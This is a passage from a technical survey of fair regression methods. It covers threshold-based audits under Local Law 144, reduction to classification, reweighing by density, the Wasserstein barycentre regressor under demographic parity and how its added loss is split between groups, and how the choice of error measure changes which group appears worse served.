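New York City's Local Law 144 requires independent bias audits of automated hiring tools. For tools that output a score, the city first proposed comparing the groups' mean scores, and later the share of each group scoring above the overall median. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023), in *Local Law 144*, tested the median rule on 77,460 candidates whom a recruitment company had scored from 0 to 100 with ten models. The company's own cutoff was 50. They checked each model for gender and for ethnicity, giving 20 cases. In four of these, the model met the four-fifths rule at one cutoff but not the other, and in three of those four it failed at the company's cutoff but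 passed at the median.

Filippi and colleagues propose looking at all cutoffs. One of their measures is the share of possible selection rates at which a group passes the four-fifths rule. In the earlier example, predicted marks are uniform from 40 to 60 in group A and from 20 to 80 in group B. Half of each group is above the median, so the groups have perfect parity under the city's rule. But if the groups are equally large, group A passes the four-fifths rule at only 59 percent of selection rates and group B at 74 percent.

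### Regression as classification at every threshold

Training can also use every cutoff, which is the most serious objection to the claim that binary methods do not transfer. Agarwal and colleagues showed that a regressor is equivalent to a set of classifiers, one for each cutoff, and that a method for fair classification can train them all at once.

The method scales outcomes and predictions to lie between 0 and 1 and divides that range into N equal intervals. The loss must not change by more than the prediction or the outcome does, which is true of half the squared error. Rounding to these intervals then changes the loss by at most 1/N.

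A rounded prediction amounts to a series of yes/no answers. With N = 10, a prediction of 0.3 means "yes" to "at least 0.1?", "at least 0.2?" and "at least 0.3?", and "no" to the other seven questions. Each additional "yes" moves the prediction up by one interval. Its cost is the resulting change in loss, multiplied by N:

c(y, z) = N · [ ℓ(y, z + 1/(2N)) − ℓ(y, z − 1/(2N)) ]

For half the squared error, this simplifies to z − y. Suppose a student's true outcome is 0.35. The cost of a "yes" is −0.25 at the threshold 0.1, −0.15 at 0.2, −0.05 at 0.3 and +0.05 at 0.4, and it keeps rising at higher thresholds. Answering "yes" to the first three questions and "no" to the rest minimizes the total cost and puts the prediction between 0.3 and 0.4. The average cost over all thresholds equals the rounded regression loss, apart from a term that does not depend on the prediction.

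Minimising the regression loss is therefore a cost-sensitive classification problem, where each mistake has its own penalty. The n people in the training data become nN examples, each pairing a person's features x with a threshold z. A single regressor f classifies every example, giving "yes" when f(x) ≥ z and "no" otherwise, so the same person cannot get "yes" at 0.4 and "no" at 0.3.

Demographic parity now becomes N constraints of the kind used for yes/no decisions, one per threshold. At each threshold, the share of "yes" answers in each group must match the overall share, within a chosen tolerance. The N thresholds are enough because a rounded prediction cannot fall between them.

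Training then alternates between adjusting penalties and retraining. If too many people in group A have predictions above 0.7, the algorithm raises the penalty for a "yes" at 0.7 for group A, lowers it for the other groups, and retrains. After many rounds it returns a mixture of the regressors from all the rounds, which draws one at random for each prediction, so two students with identical applications can get different predicted grades. Agarwal and colleagues proved that the best mixture on the grid satisfies the same parity constraints at every threshold as the best mixture without rounding, and that its loss is at most 1/N higher.

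The bound is quite loose. Agarwal and colleagues used N = 40, for which the bound allows up to 0.025 of extra loss. On the Communities and Crime data, *FairReweighing* reports an MSE of 0.020 for ordinary linear regression. Halving this gives a loss of 0.010, which the bound would allow to more than triple. In practice, rounding adds very little loss. Moving each prediction to the middle of its interval shifts it by at most 0.0125, and if these shifts are unrelated to the residuals, they add only about 0.00005 to the MSE.

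Computation is a bigger problem, since 1,000 people become 40,000 training examples. Agarwal and colleagues also offer a faster version that keeps one example per person. It calculates the prediction that would minimise each person's loss plus the current fairness penalties, substitutes this for the recorded outcome, and fits an ordinary least-squares regression. This adapts relabelling to numerical outcomes, with the penalties determining how far each grade moves. On 1,000 law students, one training call took about 3.5 seconds instead of 19. But the faster version is a heuristic, and the theoretical guarantee assumes an exact solution in every round.

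The 2019 experiments tested the new method on three datasets. The models predicted grades on Law School and violent crime rates on Communities and Crime, with race as the sensitive attribute. On these two datasets, the new method matched or beat the main baseline, a linear model whose predictions had zero correlation with race. On Adult, the models predicted the probability of earning more than $50,000, with gender as the sensitive attribute, and the baseline was a fair classification method that enforces parity at only one threshold. Across the datasets, the new method greatly reduced the largest gap between a group's distribution of predictions and the overall distribution, with little loss of accuracy except on the crime data.

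On Adult, however, the one-threshold method did slightly better, even though the test measured the gap at every threshold. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to the limits of their faster heuristics. The result also suggests that binary methods can transfer fairly well when the outcome is yes/no and only the score is continuous, which is a much easier case than predicting a grade.

Chzhen, Hebiri and Taturyan (2024), in *Regression under demographic parity constraints via unlabeled post-processing*, describe this algorithm as apparently the gold standard for general in-processing under demographic parity. They also note that its theory implies it is not computationally efficient, because the number of training rounds in its guarantee can grow roughly with the square of the number of examples. Their alternative keeps the grid but adjusts an existing regressor, using records without outcomes.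 If the regression function and the group probabilities are known, both the fairness violation and the extra loss shrink roughly in proportion to 1/√T, where T is the number of records without outcomes.

### Group cutoffs that return a number

A grid also makes it possible to rebuild group-specific cutoffs. Charpentier and colleagues, who require parity only at chosen points, derived the most accurate rule for doing so. With a single cutoff z, a person in group s whose original prediction is f(x) gets the grid value v that minimises

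π_s · (v − f(x))² + λ_s · 1{v ≤ z}

Here π_s is the group's share of the population, and the last term adds λ_s only if the new prediction is at or below the cutoff z. The algorithm sets λ_s so that the right share of each group's predictions is above z.

Suppose a college gives bursaries to students with predicted marks above 60, and wants 30 percent of each group to qualify. In group B, only 20 percent have predictions above 60, but 30 percent have predictions above 56. Raising a prediction from 56 to 60 moves it a squared distance of 16, so λ = 16π makes the change just worthwhile. With a fine grid, group B's predictions between 56 and 60 rise to just above 60, and the group's other predictions stay the same. If 30 percent of group A have predictions above 63, those between 60 and 63 fall to 60.

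The marks 56 and 63 act as group-specific cutoffs, much as in Hardt and colleagues' method, but every student still gets a predicted mark. Students who move across the cutoff end up with almost the same prediction, so a college can no longer rank them. The rule also requires each student's group membership to make a prediction.

The number of grid levels, K, involves a trade-off. The extra loss from rounding is at most proportional to 1/K, but the bound on the fairness violation contains a term K²/N, where N is now the number of records without outcomes that the algorithm uses for calibration. Doubling K therefore requires about four times as many records to keep that term constant.

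### Densities in place of counts

Reweighing could work on binned grades, but a developer would have to decide where the bins begin and end. *FairReweighing* instead estimates how densely the data are packed around each point. One version counts the neighbours within a fixed radius. The other uses kernel density estimation, which places a small bell curve on every data point and adds the curves up. The weight keeps the same form, with densities ρ in place of shares:

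W(a, y) = ρ(a) · ρ(y) / ρ(a, y)

Suppose two groups are equally large, and around a grade of 3.5 the density is 0.4 in group A and 0.1 in group B. The overall density is 0.25, so the weight is 0.5 × 0.25 / (0.5 × 0.4) = 0.625 in group A and 0.5 × 0.25 / (0.5 × 0.1) = 2.5 in group B. After weighting, grades around 3.5 are equally common in both groups, even if no two students have the same grade. On two binary datasets, about credit risk and heart disease, both versions gave the same results as ordinary reweighing on every reported measure.

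The paper proves that a model trained with these weights satisfies separation on its training data if the features are independent of group among people with the same outcome. This assumption is very strong, since among students with the same grade, school and test scores would have to carry no information about group. The assumption also makes the theorem much less useful, because any regressor that uses only such features satisfies separation even without the weights, so the developer could just delete the group label. The case for the method therefore depends on experiments.

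One of these used simulated data on how high 5,000 people can jump, for which the true densities are known. The measure was the conditional mutual information between predictions and gender, which is zero under separation. It was 0.157 with ordinary training, 0.008 with weights based on the true densities, and 0.016 or 0.017 with weights based on estimated densities, so estimation lost little of the improvement. The MSE was about 0.02 in every case.

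The table gives results for real data, averaged over 20 random splits, with race as the sensitive attribute. Narasimhan and colleagues' 2020 method imposes fairness on how a model ranks pairs of people.

| Method | Law School: MSE | Information | Crime: MSE | Information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.073 | 0.056 | 0.020 | 0.191 |
| Berk and colleagues | 0.075 | 0.023 | 0.024 | 0.043 |
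| Agarwal and colleagues | 0.075 | 0.024 | 0.024 | 0.046 |
| Narasimhan and colleagues | 0.073 | 0.036 | 0.029 | 0.065 |
| *FairReweighing*, neighbours | 0.074 | 0.014 | 0.024 | 0.022 |
| *FairReweighing*, kernel | 0.079 | 0.017 | 0.023 | 0.023 |

*FairReweighing* comes closest to separation on both datasets, with a similar loss of accuracy. But the comparison favours it, as the paper acknowledges, because none of the other methods was designed to achieve separation. The scores also depend on the choice of auxiliary classifier, a weakness that Almajed and colleagues found in the closely related ratio measure. The improvement over ordinary training seems more reliable than its ranking among the fairness methods.

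Density estimates also allow sensitive attributes that are themselves numbers. In another test on the crime data, *FairReweighing* adjusted for the percentages of Black, White and Asian residents at once. The kernel version lowered the information measure from 0.201 to 0.022 for the Black percentage and from 0.274 to 0.022 for the White percentage. For the Asian percentage, the measure stayed at 0.002. Accuracy fell noticeably in this test, with the share of variance that the model explains dropping from 64 to 49 percent.

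The original algorithms therefore do not transfer to regression, but their ideas can be adapted. A regressor has no natural cutoff, and exact grades rarely repeat, so a developer can work with many thresholds or with nearby grades instead. Discretisation is easier to accept because its error has a known bound and shrinks as the grid gets finer. Density estimation has no comparable guarantee here. Nobody knows the true densities of real data, and *FairReweighing* acknowledges that it can be hard to tell whether a poor result comes from a poor estimate. For demographic parity with known group membership, developers can avoid the grid because the most accurate fair regressor has an explicit formula.

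## The best regressor under demographic parity

Among regressors that satisfy demographic parity exactly, the one with the lowest mean squared error adjusts each person's ordinary prediction. It finds that prediction's rank within the person's own group, then averages the predictions at that rank in every group, weighting each group by its share of the population. Chzhen and colleagues proved that this regressor is optimal. Le Gouic and colleagues' independent result also covers predictions made up of several numbers.

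### Matching ranks across groups

Suppose an ordinary regressor predicts salaries for applicants from two groups. In thousands of dollars, its predictions are normally distributed with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10 in group A, and with a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 20 in group B. An applicant from group A with a prediction of 60 is one standard deviation above the group's mean, ahead of 84 percent of the group. An applicant at the same rank in group B has a prediction of 80. If the groups are equally large, the best regressor under demographic parity predicts 70 for both applicants.

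| Position in own group | Ordinary, group A | Ordinary, group B | Fair, equal groups | Fair, A 20% and B 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 standard deviations below mean | 30 | 20 | 25 | 22 |
| 1 below | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| At the mean | 50 | 60 | 55 | 58 |
| 1 above | 60 | 80 | 70 | 76 |
| 2 above | 70 | 100 | 85 | 94 |

With groups of equal size, the fair predictions have a mean of 55 and a standard deviation of 15 in both groups, so parity holds at every cutoff. The order of people within each group stays the same.

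The proof uses the Wasserstein distance. To turn one distribution of predictions into another, we pair each old prediction x with a new one y. The squared Wasserstein-2 distance is the lowest possible average of (x − y)² over all such pairings. For single numbers, the best pairing keeps everyone in order. If two people with predictions of 40 and 60 must end up with 50 and 70, keeping their order costs 10² + 10² = 200, while swapping them costs 30² + 10² = 1,000. If Q₁(u) and Q₂(u) are the predictions at rank u in the two distributions, the distance is therefore

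W² = average over all ranks u of [Q₁(u) − Q₂(u)]²

For two normal distributions, W² equals the squared difference in means plus the squared difference in standard deviations. In the salary example, W² = 10² + 10² = 200.

A barycentre is the distribution closest on average to several others. With group shares p₁, …, p_k and prediction distributions ν₁, …, ν_k, it is the ν that minimises

p₁ · W²(ν₁, ν) + … + p_k · W²(ν_k, ν)

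Now let f\* be the best ordinary regressor, E[Y | X, G]. The squared error of any other regressor g equals the error of f\* plus the average of (f\* − g)², so the best fair regressor is the one that moves predictions least. Parity requires it to give every group the same distribution ν. Moving group s there costs at least W²(ν_s, ν), and keeping people in order achieves exactly that. The best ν is then the barycentre. At each rank, the number with the lowest weighted sum of squared distances from the groups' predictions is their weighted mean, which gives the formula

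g\*(x, s) = p₁ · Q₁(u) + … + p_k · Q_k(u), where u is the person's rank in group s.

The minimum of the sum above equals the increase in mean squared error. In the example with equal groups, each prediction moves halfway towards the other group's prediction at the same rank, so the mean squared error rises by 200/4 = 50, which corresponds to a typical shift of about $7,000. The theorem assumes that each group's predictions have a density, so that no block of people shares exactly the same prediction, and that the regressor is allowed to use group membership.

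### The algorithm

Nobody has the true f\* or the true distributions, so Chzhen and colleagues estimate them by post-processing an existing regressor.

1. Train any regressor on records with outcomes.
2. Collect more records from each group, which do not need outcomes, and split each group's records into two halves.
3. Predict for all of them, add a tiny random number to each prediction to break ties, and sort each half.
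4. For a new person, find the rank of their prediction in one half of their own group's list.
5. Look up that rank in the other half of every group's list, and return the weighted average.

The sorting happens once, after which each new prediction needs only a quick search in a sorted list.

The fairness guarantee holds for any starting regressor and any distribution of the data. If the smaller group has N records without outcomes, the expected KS distance is at most 6/√(N + 1). To guarantee an expected distance of at most 0.1, a developer needs about 3,600 records from that group, which can be a lot for a small minority. The accuracy guarantee requires a starting regressor close to f\* and densities that are neither too high nor too close to zero.

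In 2020, Chzhen and colleagues tested the method on five datasets. The table gives their results for random forests, which average many decision trees, alongside results for the reduction method of Agarwal and colleagues. NLSY is a US survey of young people.

| Dataset and outcome | Ordinary: MSE | KS | Agarwal: MSE | KS | Chzhen: MSE | KS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Communities and Crime, crime rate | 0.020 | 0.45 | 0.029 | 0.13 | 0.033 | 0.08 |
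| Law School, grades | 0.046 | 0.11 | 0.050 | 0.04 | 0.064 | 0.02 |
| NLSY, grades | 0.055 | 0.55 | 0.065 | 0.07 | 0.070 | 0.03 |
| Portuguese schools, final grade | 3.59 | 0.45 | 3.87 | 0.07 | 4.18 | 0.02 |
| One university, first-semester grades | 1.31 | 0.10 | 1.40 | 0.02 | 1.49 | 0.01 |

The new method came closest to parity on every dataset and had the highest error of the three. Since the two fair methods reached different KS distances, we cannot tell from the table which is more accurate at the same level of parity.

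The crime result fits the theorem well. The two groups of communities were almost equally large, with mean crime rates of 0.35 and 0.13. W² is at least the squared difference in means, so full parity should add at least 0.22²/4 = 0.012 to the MSE. The actual increase was 0.013. On Law School, the MSE rose by 0.018 even though the groups' predictions were already close, so estimation error probably contributed. The KS distance of 0.02 for the Portuguese schools is hard to trust, because the test set had only about 195 students and sampling noise alone usually produces a larger distance.

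### Who bears the added loss

The theorem gives the total added loss but does not divide it between groups. With two groups, the division takes one line of algebra. At rank u, a member of group 1 moves from Q₁(u) to p₁Q₁(u) + p₂Q₂(u), a shift of p₂ · [Q₂(u) − Q₁(u)]. Squaring and averaging gives

added loss in group 1 = p₂² · W²

added loss in group 2 = p₁² · W²

added loss overall = p₁p₂ · W²

Each group's added loss increases with the relative size of the other group. If group A is 20 percent of applicants and group B is 80 percent, the added loss is 0.64 × 200 = 128 in group A and 0.04 × 200 = 8 in group B. The average added loss per person is therefore 16 times as large in the minority as in the majority. The overall added loss is only 32, compared with 50 for equal groups, so an auditor who looks at total error would conclude that parity had become less harmful to accuracy.

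The imbalance arises because the formula preserves the average prediction at each rank. At one standard deviation above the mean, the predicted salary of one applicant in group A rises by 16, from 60 to 76, which offsets a fall of 4 for each of four applicants in group B.

The figure of 128 does not measure the size of the harm, because squared loss compares predictions with recorded outcomes, which may themselves be biased. If employers have underpaid group A, moving a typical member's prediction from 50 to 58 increases the measured error but may bring the prediction closer to a fair salary. Most of group A gains money in this example. The calculation is more worrying when the recorded outcomes are accurate and people need accurate predictions. If the numbers were medical costs and the minority had the higher costs, the same formula would systematically underestimate what its members need.

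A developer could also choose different weights. Averaging the two groups equally, whatever their sizes, would add 50 to each group's loss and raise the overall figure from 32 to 50. (Combining parity with equal total loss in each group requires a different regressor, since ordinary training may already serve one group worse.)

### A lower bound on the two groups' errors

The barycentre formula uses each person's group directly, which the law often forbids. Zhao (2021), in *Costs and Benefits of Fair Regression*, studied regressors that receive only the other features. If such a regressor satisfies parity, then

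error in group 1 + error in group 2 ≥ W(outcomes in group 1, outcomes in group 2)

where error means the square root of the MSE. A similar bound holds for the mean absolute error, in which case the two errors must add up to at least the difference between the groups' mean outcomes.

By the triangle inequality, the Wasserstein distance between the two groups' outcomes is at most the sum of three distances: from group 1's outcomes to group 1's predictions, from group 1's predictions to group 2's predictions, and from group 2's predictions to group 2's outcomes. Parity makes the second distance zero. The first and third are each at most that group's error, because matching every prediction with the same person's outcome is one possible pairing, and the Wasserstein distance uses the pairing with the smallest error.

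Zhao gives an example in which a regressor attains the bound. The features have the same normal distribution in both groups, so every regressor that uses only the features satisfies parity. A weighted sum of the features, Z, has a standard deviation of 1, and outcomes are Z − 1 in one group and Z + 1 in the other. The distance between the outcome distributions is 2, and predicting Z gives an error of 1 in each group.

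The barycentre regressor attains the same bound when outcomes contain no noise. In the salary example, W is √200, or 14.1. If the groups are equal in size, each has an error of 7.1. If one group is a 20 percent minority, its error is 11.3 and the majority's is 2.8, again totalling 14.1. Group sizes therefore change only how the error is divided between the groups. Zhao likewise warns that overall error can be small even when a minority's error is large, and recommends judging regressors by the unweighted average of the groups' errors.

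Zhao also claims that parity reduces accuracy less for regressors without access to the attribute than for regressors with it. But the proof compares a lower bound on the overall error without access, the smaller group's share times W, with the exact minimum with access, which is √(p₁p₂) · W by the barycentre theorem. In the example with a 20 percent minority, these are 2.8 and 5.7. The true minimum without access is also at least 5.7, since a regressor with access can always ignore the attribute.

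The claim is more plausible if "cost" means the increase in error relative to ordinary training. In Zhao's normal example, the best regressor without access to the group attribute already has an error of 1, and parity does not increase it, while parity raises the error of the best regressor with access from 0 to 1. The two are then equally accurate. Even in this sense, the claim does not hold in general. If the features determine every outcome exactly, both ordinary regressors have zero error, and parity raises the error of the one without access by at least as much as the other's. Forbidding use of the attribute never makes the best fair regressor more accurate.

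In an experiment on Law School data, Zhao penalized the Wasserstein distance between the groups' internal representations in a neural network. The penalty reduced the KS distance from 0.296 to 0.048, while overall error rose only from 0.034 to 0.035. This is consistent with the bound, because the bound limits total error and the ordinary network already had substantial error.

### How far individual predictions move

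An average added loss can hide very large changes in individual predictions. Ruf and Detyniecki (2021), in *Implementing Fair Regression In The Real World*, considered these changes from the perspective of an insurer that replaces its pricing model with a fairer one. They compared an ordinary and a fair regressor's predictions for the same 1,000 randomly chosen records. Their fair regressors came from Agarwal and colleagues' reduction, so the results do not measure the barycentre method.

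On the crime data, where outcomes run from 0 to 1, the fair version of an ordinary linear regression reduced the parity gap from 0.485 to 0.063. Predictions fell by 0.063 on average, but one community's fell by 0.722 and another's rose by 0.125. Ruf and Detyniecki argue that changes this large would be unworkable in insurance, because customers whose prices jumped would leave.

The fall of 0.722 seems to come from the fairness constraint. When the constraint was loose enough to return the gap to 0.480, the largest fall was only 0.024. The rise of 0.125 is probably unrelated to the constraint, since almost exactly the same figure appears in 10 of the 12 runs with linear regression, including the loosest. Replacing one type of model with another also changes predictions. When the starting model was a random forest, some predictions rose by up to 0.421 under the loosest constraint, though the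 parity gap had hardly changed.

The results on the Adult income data are less useful. Some predicted probabilities changed by almost 1, but in 12 of the 18 runs the model meant to be fair had a larger parity gap than the ordinary one, so those changes cannot be what was needed to make the predictions fair.

Ruf and Detyniecki suggest several repairs. An insurer can cap individual increases, which protects customers but reduces revenue and can undo some of the parity. The insurer can also subtract the average change from every fair prediction, which keeps revenue constant and leaves the parity gap unchanged. The barycentre formula would not need this second repair because it preserves the average prediction. It also makes individual changes easy to explain, since each person moves towards the other groups' predictions at their own rank. The changes can still be large where those predictions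 are far apart. In the salary example with a 20 percent minority, someone in group A who is two standard deviations above the mean moves from 70 to 94.

### Does post-processing waste data?

In *Meta Optimality for Demographic Parity Constrained Regression via Post-Processing*, Fukuchi (2025) proved that, under certain conditions, training a regressor for accuracy and correcting it afterwards needs no more data than learning a fair regressor directly, apart from constant factors. The standard of comparison is minimax error, the lowest worst-case error that any algorithm can guarantee over a class of possible data distributions.

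In this setting, the minimax error of fair regression is at least that of ordinary regression. It is at most a constant times the ordinary error, plus the error from estimating the maps that carry each group's predictions to the barycentre. These maps are fairly easy to learn because they are increasing functions of a single number, while an ordinary regressor may have to learn from images, text or hundreds of features. In such cases, most of the error comes from the ordinary regression problem. A developer can then correct the best available regressor, and the corrected regressor's error will shrink with more data at the best possible rate.

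Chzhen and colleagues proved a similar bound, but their error could not shrink faster than 1/√n. Fukuchi obtains faster rates when the maps are smooth, and needs weaker assumptions about the starting regressor. The maps still must not be too steep or too flat anywhere, and parity holds only in the limit of large samples. The algorithm is also harder to run than one that sorts lists, because it searches over sets of functions that must fit together exactly.

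### Other losses

The weighted average is specific to squared error. *Fair Regression under Demographic Parity* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) extends the result to many other losses, including absolute error, the pinball loss used to predict quantiles, the Huber loss (squared for small errors and absolute for large ones) and the usual loss for predicting counts. In each case the best fair regressor still converts a person's prediction to a rank in their own group, then applies one increasing function Q to everyone's rank. Only Q changes with the loss. At each rank, Q returns the prediction with the lowest expected loss for everyone at that rank, across groups.

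The choice of loss can make the minority's position worse. In the earlier example, applicants one standard deviation above their group's mean have predictions of 60 in the 20 percent minority and 80 in the majority. If actual salaries vary around these predictions with a standard deviation of 5, minimizing squared error gives everyone at this rank 76. Minimizing absolute error gives them the median salary of the combined population at this rank, which is about 78.4. As the noise shrinks, this median approaches 80, so nearly all of the change is to the minority's predictions.

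That median usually has no explicit formula, so Feng and colleagues estimate Q from data. They fit a separate regressor for each group, convert predictions to ranks, pool the groups, and fit the increasing function of rank that best predicts the outcomes under the chosen loss. Unlike Chzhen and colleagues' correction, this last step requires records with outcomes, but it uses only one function for all groups, which helps when some groups are small.

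They tested this on the crime data with four racial categories, predicting the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles over 100 random splits. The method had a lower pinball loss than an earlier approach by Liu and colleagues (2022), and kept the KS distance low. The lower loss is expected, since the earlier approach finds the fair predictor closest to the ordinary one in squared distance, rather than the one that minimises the pinball loss. In simulations with the Huber loss, imposing parity increased the loss by more as the built-in difference between the groups grew from 1 to 5.

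### Comparing people of similar ability

Under full parity, the formula compares each person with their whole group. Generali Lince, Gaucher and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport*, apply the same formula among people with the same underlying ability. They aim for counterfactual fairness, which requires that a person's distribution of predictions would stay the same if their sensitive attribute were different but their ability were unchanged. They prove that, in their causal model, this is equivalent to demographic parity at every level of ability.

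To predict a student's grade, the regressor ranks the student among members of their own group with the same ability, then averages the groups' predictions at that rank and ability. Since ability is continuous, the algorithm divides it into intervals. Wider intervals mix students of different ability, and narrower ones contain fewer students. With the best interval width, the bounds on the unfairness and the extra loss both shrink roughly as n^(−1/3), where n is the number of records, so halving either bound takes around eight times as many records. Generali Lince and colleagues also prove that no method can improve much on this rate for the extra loss.

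The assumptions are strong. Ability must have the same distribution in every group, and a known function must recover it exactly from the features and the group label. In practice, someone has to estimate ability from homework or test scores, and any bias in that estimate will also bias the comparison.

### Parity at chosen points

Another way to lose less accuracy is to require only partial parity. Charpentier and colleagues require parity only at selected cutoffs or quantiles, which are the same for every group. One variant requires the same share of each group to be above a cutoff, without fixing that share in advance.

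Suppose the two groups of applicants are equally large and must have the same share of predicted salaries above 70. Before any correction, the share is 2 percent in group A and 31 percent in group B. The smallest change to the predictions that achieves this raises group A's predictions between 60 and 70 to just above 70, and lowers group B's predictions between 70 and 80 to 70. Both shares become 16 percent, and all other predictions stay the same.

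A developer can also relax parity across the whole distribution, which is the idea behind Wang, Zhang and Wong's approximate parity. A simple version moves every prediction halfway to its barycentre value. The table compares the options using figures calculated from the two normal distributions.

| Requirement | Added squared loss | KS distance | Group A above 70 | Group B above 70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
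| None | 0 | 0.345 | 2% | 31% |
| Equal shares above 70 | 5.3 | 0.341 | 16% | 16% |
| Halfway to full parity | 12.5 | 0.176 | 8% | 24% |
| Full parity | 50 | 0 | 16% | 16% |

If the only decision is who earns more than 70, enforcing parity at that cutoff alone achieves the same result as full parity and loses about a tenth as much accuracy. But it leaves the KS distance almost unchanged, and a different decision at 60 would still favour group B heavily. Going halfway to full parity loses a quarter as much accuracy as going all the way and roughly halves the gap everywhere, but it doesn't make the groups equal at either cutoff.

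Charpentier and colleagues' experiments show the same pattern. They simulated 4,000 people at a time, 30 times over, with outcomes at least 15 points higher on average in one group than for similar people in the other. They required parity at three cutoffs, over a range, or everywhere. Full parity made the groups' distributions overlap almost completely but distorted predictions substantially. The local versions reduced the gaps where required and changed less elsewhere. The choice of target also mattered, since forcing one group to match the other's quartiles could increase the loss considerably when the two were far apart. Results on the crime data were similar.

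Their main warning is that someone can choose cutoffs that hide disparities elsewhere, and then present the model as compliant. They recommend publishing the cutoffs, repeating the analysis with different ones, and checking each group's errors as well as its predictions.

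## Measuring a group's utility by its loss

Demographic parity compares the predictions that groups receive, regardless of their accuracy. Other criteria compare group utility, meaning how well a model serves each group. For a classifier, researchers usually measure utility by accuracy, the share of a group's members whom the model classifies correctly. For a regressor, they usually use the group's average loss, so a higher number means lower utility. This is convenient because training already requires a loss, but it involves choices that accuracy does not.

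### Worst group, largest gap, total gap

Wang and colleagues report five numbers for each regressor. Suppose three groups make up 50, 30 and 20 percent of the population and have MSEs of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6.

| Measure | Definition | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Utility | MSE over everyone | 0.31 |
| Worst-group utility (WU) | Highest group MSE | 0.6 |
| Maximum utility disparity (MUD) | Highest group MSE minus lowest | 0.4 |
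| Total utility disparity (TUD) | Sum of each group's distance from the overall MSE | 0.41 |
| VAR | Variance of individual people's losses | Needs individual data |

The paper prints the total disparity as Σ(u_k − ū), where u_k is a group's utility and ū is the overall average. Without absolute values, positive and negative terms would cancel, and the sum would always be zero for groups of equal size. The results suggest that Wang and colleagues actually added up absolute distances. On AgeDB, a collection of face photographs for predicting age, they compare two groups in a ratio of 4 to 6, and the total disparity equals the maximum disparity for every method. With two groups, the absolute distances from the overall average always add up to the gap between the groups, whereas the signed sum would be a fifth of that gap.

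VAR requires no group labels. The paper calls it the variance of prediction error, but it must be the variance of the squared errors, because it is zero for a regressor whose residuals are all close to +0.5 or −0.5. A low VAR limits the gap between any two groups that make up the population. If their shares are p and 1 − p, then

p(1 − p) · gap² ≤ VAR,

since differences between groups are only part of the total variation. On a version of the Law School data with yes/no outcomes recorded as 0 or 1, ordinary training had a VAR of 0.049. The gap between two equal halves of the population can then be at most 0.44. For a group of 1 percent the bound is 2.2, which is useless because these squared errors rarely exceed 1. A low VAR therefore protects large groups and guarantees very little to small ones.

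A small gap also means little unless the overall loss is known. On the same data, ordinary training had an overall MSE of 0.129 and a maximum disparity of 0.073. Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO), a training method that gives more weight to people with high losses, reduced the disparity to 0.001 but had an MSE of 0.249. It produced a uniform regressor, which predicts about 0.5 for everyone. Even the worst-off group's MSE rose, from 0.198 to 0.250.

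### Counting mistakes and adding up losses

Accuracy runs from 0 to 100 percent, and a gap of 5 points means 5 more mistakes per 100 people. A loss has units and usually no upper limit. If a university converts grades from a 4-point to a 100-point scale, an MSE gap of 0.04 becomes a gap of 25, although nothing has changed for the students. Wang and colleagues report an MSE of 0.41 for ordinary training on the crime data, while *FairReweighing* reports 0.020, most likely because the two papers scaled the crime rates differently. Dividing the highest group loss by the lowest removes the units, but then losses of 0.001 and 0.004 look as unequal as losses of 1 and 4.

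Accuracy has the opposite weakness of being coarse, since it changes only when a prediction crosses the threshold. If a model raises the predicted probability of reoffending from 0.51 to 0.99 for someone who did reoffend, its accuracy stays the same while the squared error falls from 0.24 to 0.0001. A developer can therefore narrow a gap in loss by changing many predictions slightly, even if none of them crosses the threshold.

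Wang and colleagues saw this on COMPAS, a dataset of criminal defendants, with a method that makes individual losses more similar. When they treated the yes/no outcome as a number, the method reduced the largest gap in MSE from 0.025 to 0.009 and left the overall MSE at about 0.23. In classification, the largest gap in accuracy fell only from 7.2 to 6.3 percentage points, which could easily be chance. They conclude that regression leaves more room to improve fairness without losing accuracy. But COMPAS is a weak example because predicting 0.5 for everyone already gives an MSE of 0.25.

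### The choice of loss decides who is worse off

Suppose a model's error is 2 for everyone in group A. In group B, it is 0 for 90 percent of people and 10 for the rest.

| Measure | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute error | 2 | 1 |
| Mean squared error | 4 | 10 |
| Median absolute error | 2 | 0 |
| Share with an error above 5 | 0% | 10% |

Group A is worse off by absolute error and group B by squared error. If we raise each error to a power before averaging, the worse-off group changes from A to B at a power of about 1.43. We can't choose the power on statistical grounds alone, because the right one depends on how harm grows with the size of the error. If the numbers are delivery times in minutes, an error of 2 hardly matters, and even 10 may be tolerable. If they are drug doses, an error of 10 could be dangerous, and only group B has errors that large.

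An auditor can avoid choosing a power by checking which group has the largest errors. *A Rank Graduation metric for Algorithmic fairness* (2026) proposes a way to do this for predicted probabilities. It ranks people's errors and examines disparities among the fraction of the population with the largest errors, for a range of fractions. In the example, if the groups are equally large, the 5 percent of people with the largest errors all belong to group B.

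Using relative instead of absolute errors can also reverse which group has the larger error. Suppose a tax office overvalues a $100,000 house by $10,000 and a $400,000 house by $20,000. The dollar error is twice as large for the expensive house, but the relative error is 10 percent for the cheap house and 5 percent for the expensive one. With a 1 percent property tax, the owner of the cheap house pays an extra $100 on what should be a $1,000 bill, and the owner of the expensive house pays an extra $200 on what should be a $4,000 bill. If one group mostly owns cheap houses and the other mostly owns expensive ones, which group the model serves worse depends on whether the auditor uses dollar or relative error.

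Gursoy and Kakadiaris (2022), in *Error Parity Fairness*, consider relative errors more relevant in many applications, but warn that they become very large when outcomes are near zero. For example, an error of 5 on an outcome of 1 is 500 percent. Relative errors are also asymmetric when outcomes and predictions cannot be negative, because a prediction can be at most 100 percent too low but any amount too high. Dividing by the average of the prediction and the outcome reduces both problems. Gursoy and Kakadiaris recommend repeating the analysis with each plausible error measure.

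The MSE also doesn't show the direction of errors. Suppose an insurer charges each customer their predicted cost. In group A, half the residuals are +10 and half are −10. In group B they are all −10, so the model predicts $10 too much for everyone. Both groups have an MSE of 100, but group A pays the right amount on average, while every member of group B overpays. The MSE is the square of the average residual plus the variance of the residuals. All 100 comes from the variance in group A and from the average in group B, so an auditor who reports the two parts separately will catch the difference.

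Gursoy and Kakadiaris think absolute error is rarely appropriate, because predicting too high usually has different consequences from predicting too low. That seems right for prices, loans and payments, but less convincing for arrival times or doses, where errors in either direction do harm.

### Whose utility is it?

An accurate prediction is useful to whoever acts on it, such as a lender, but the person the model assesses may want something else. For example, a loan applicant would usually prefer a larger loan to a more accurate estimate of what they can repay.

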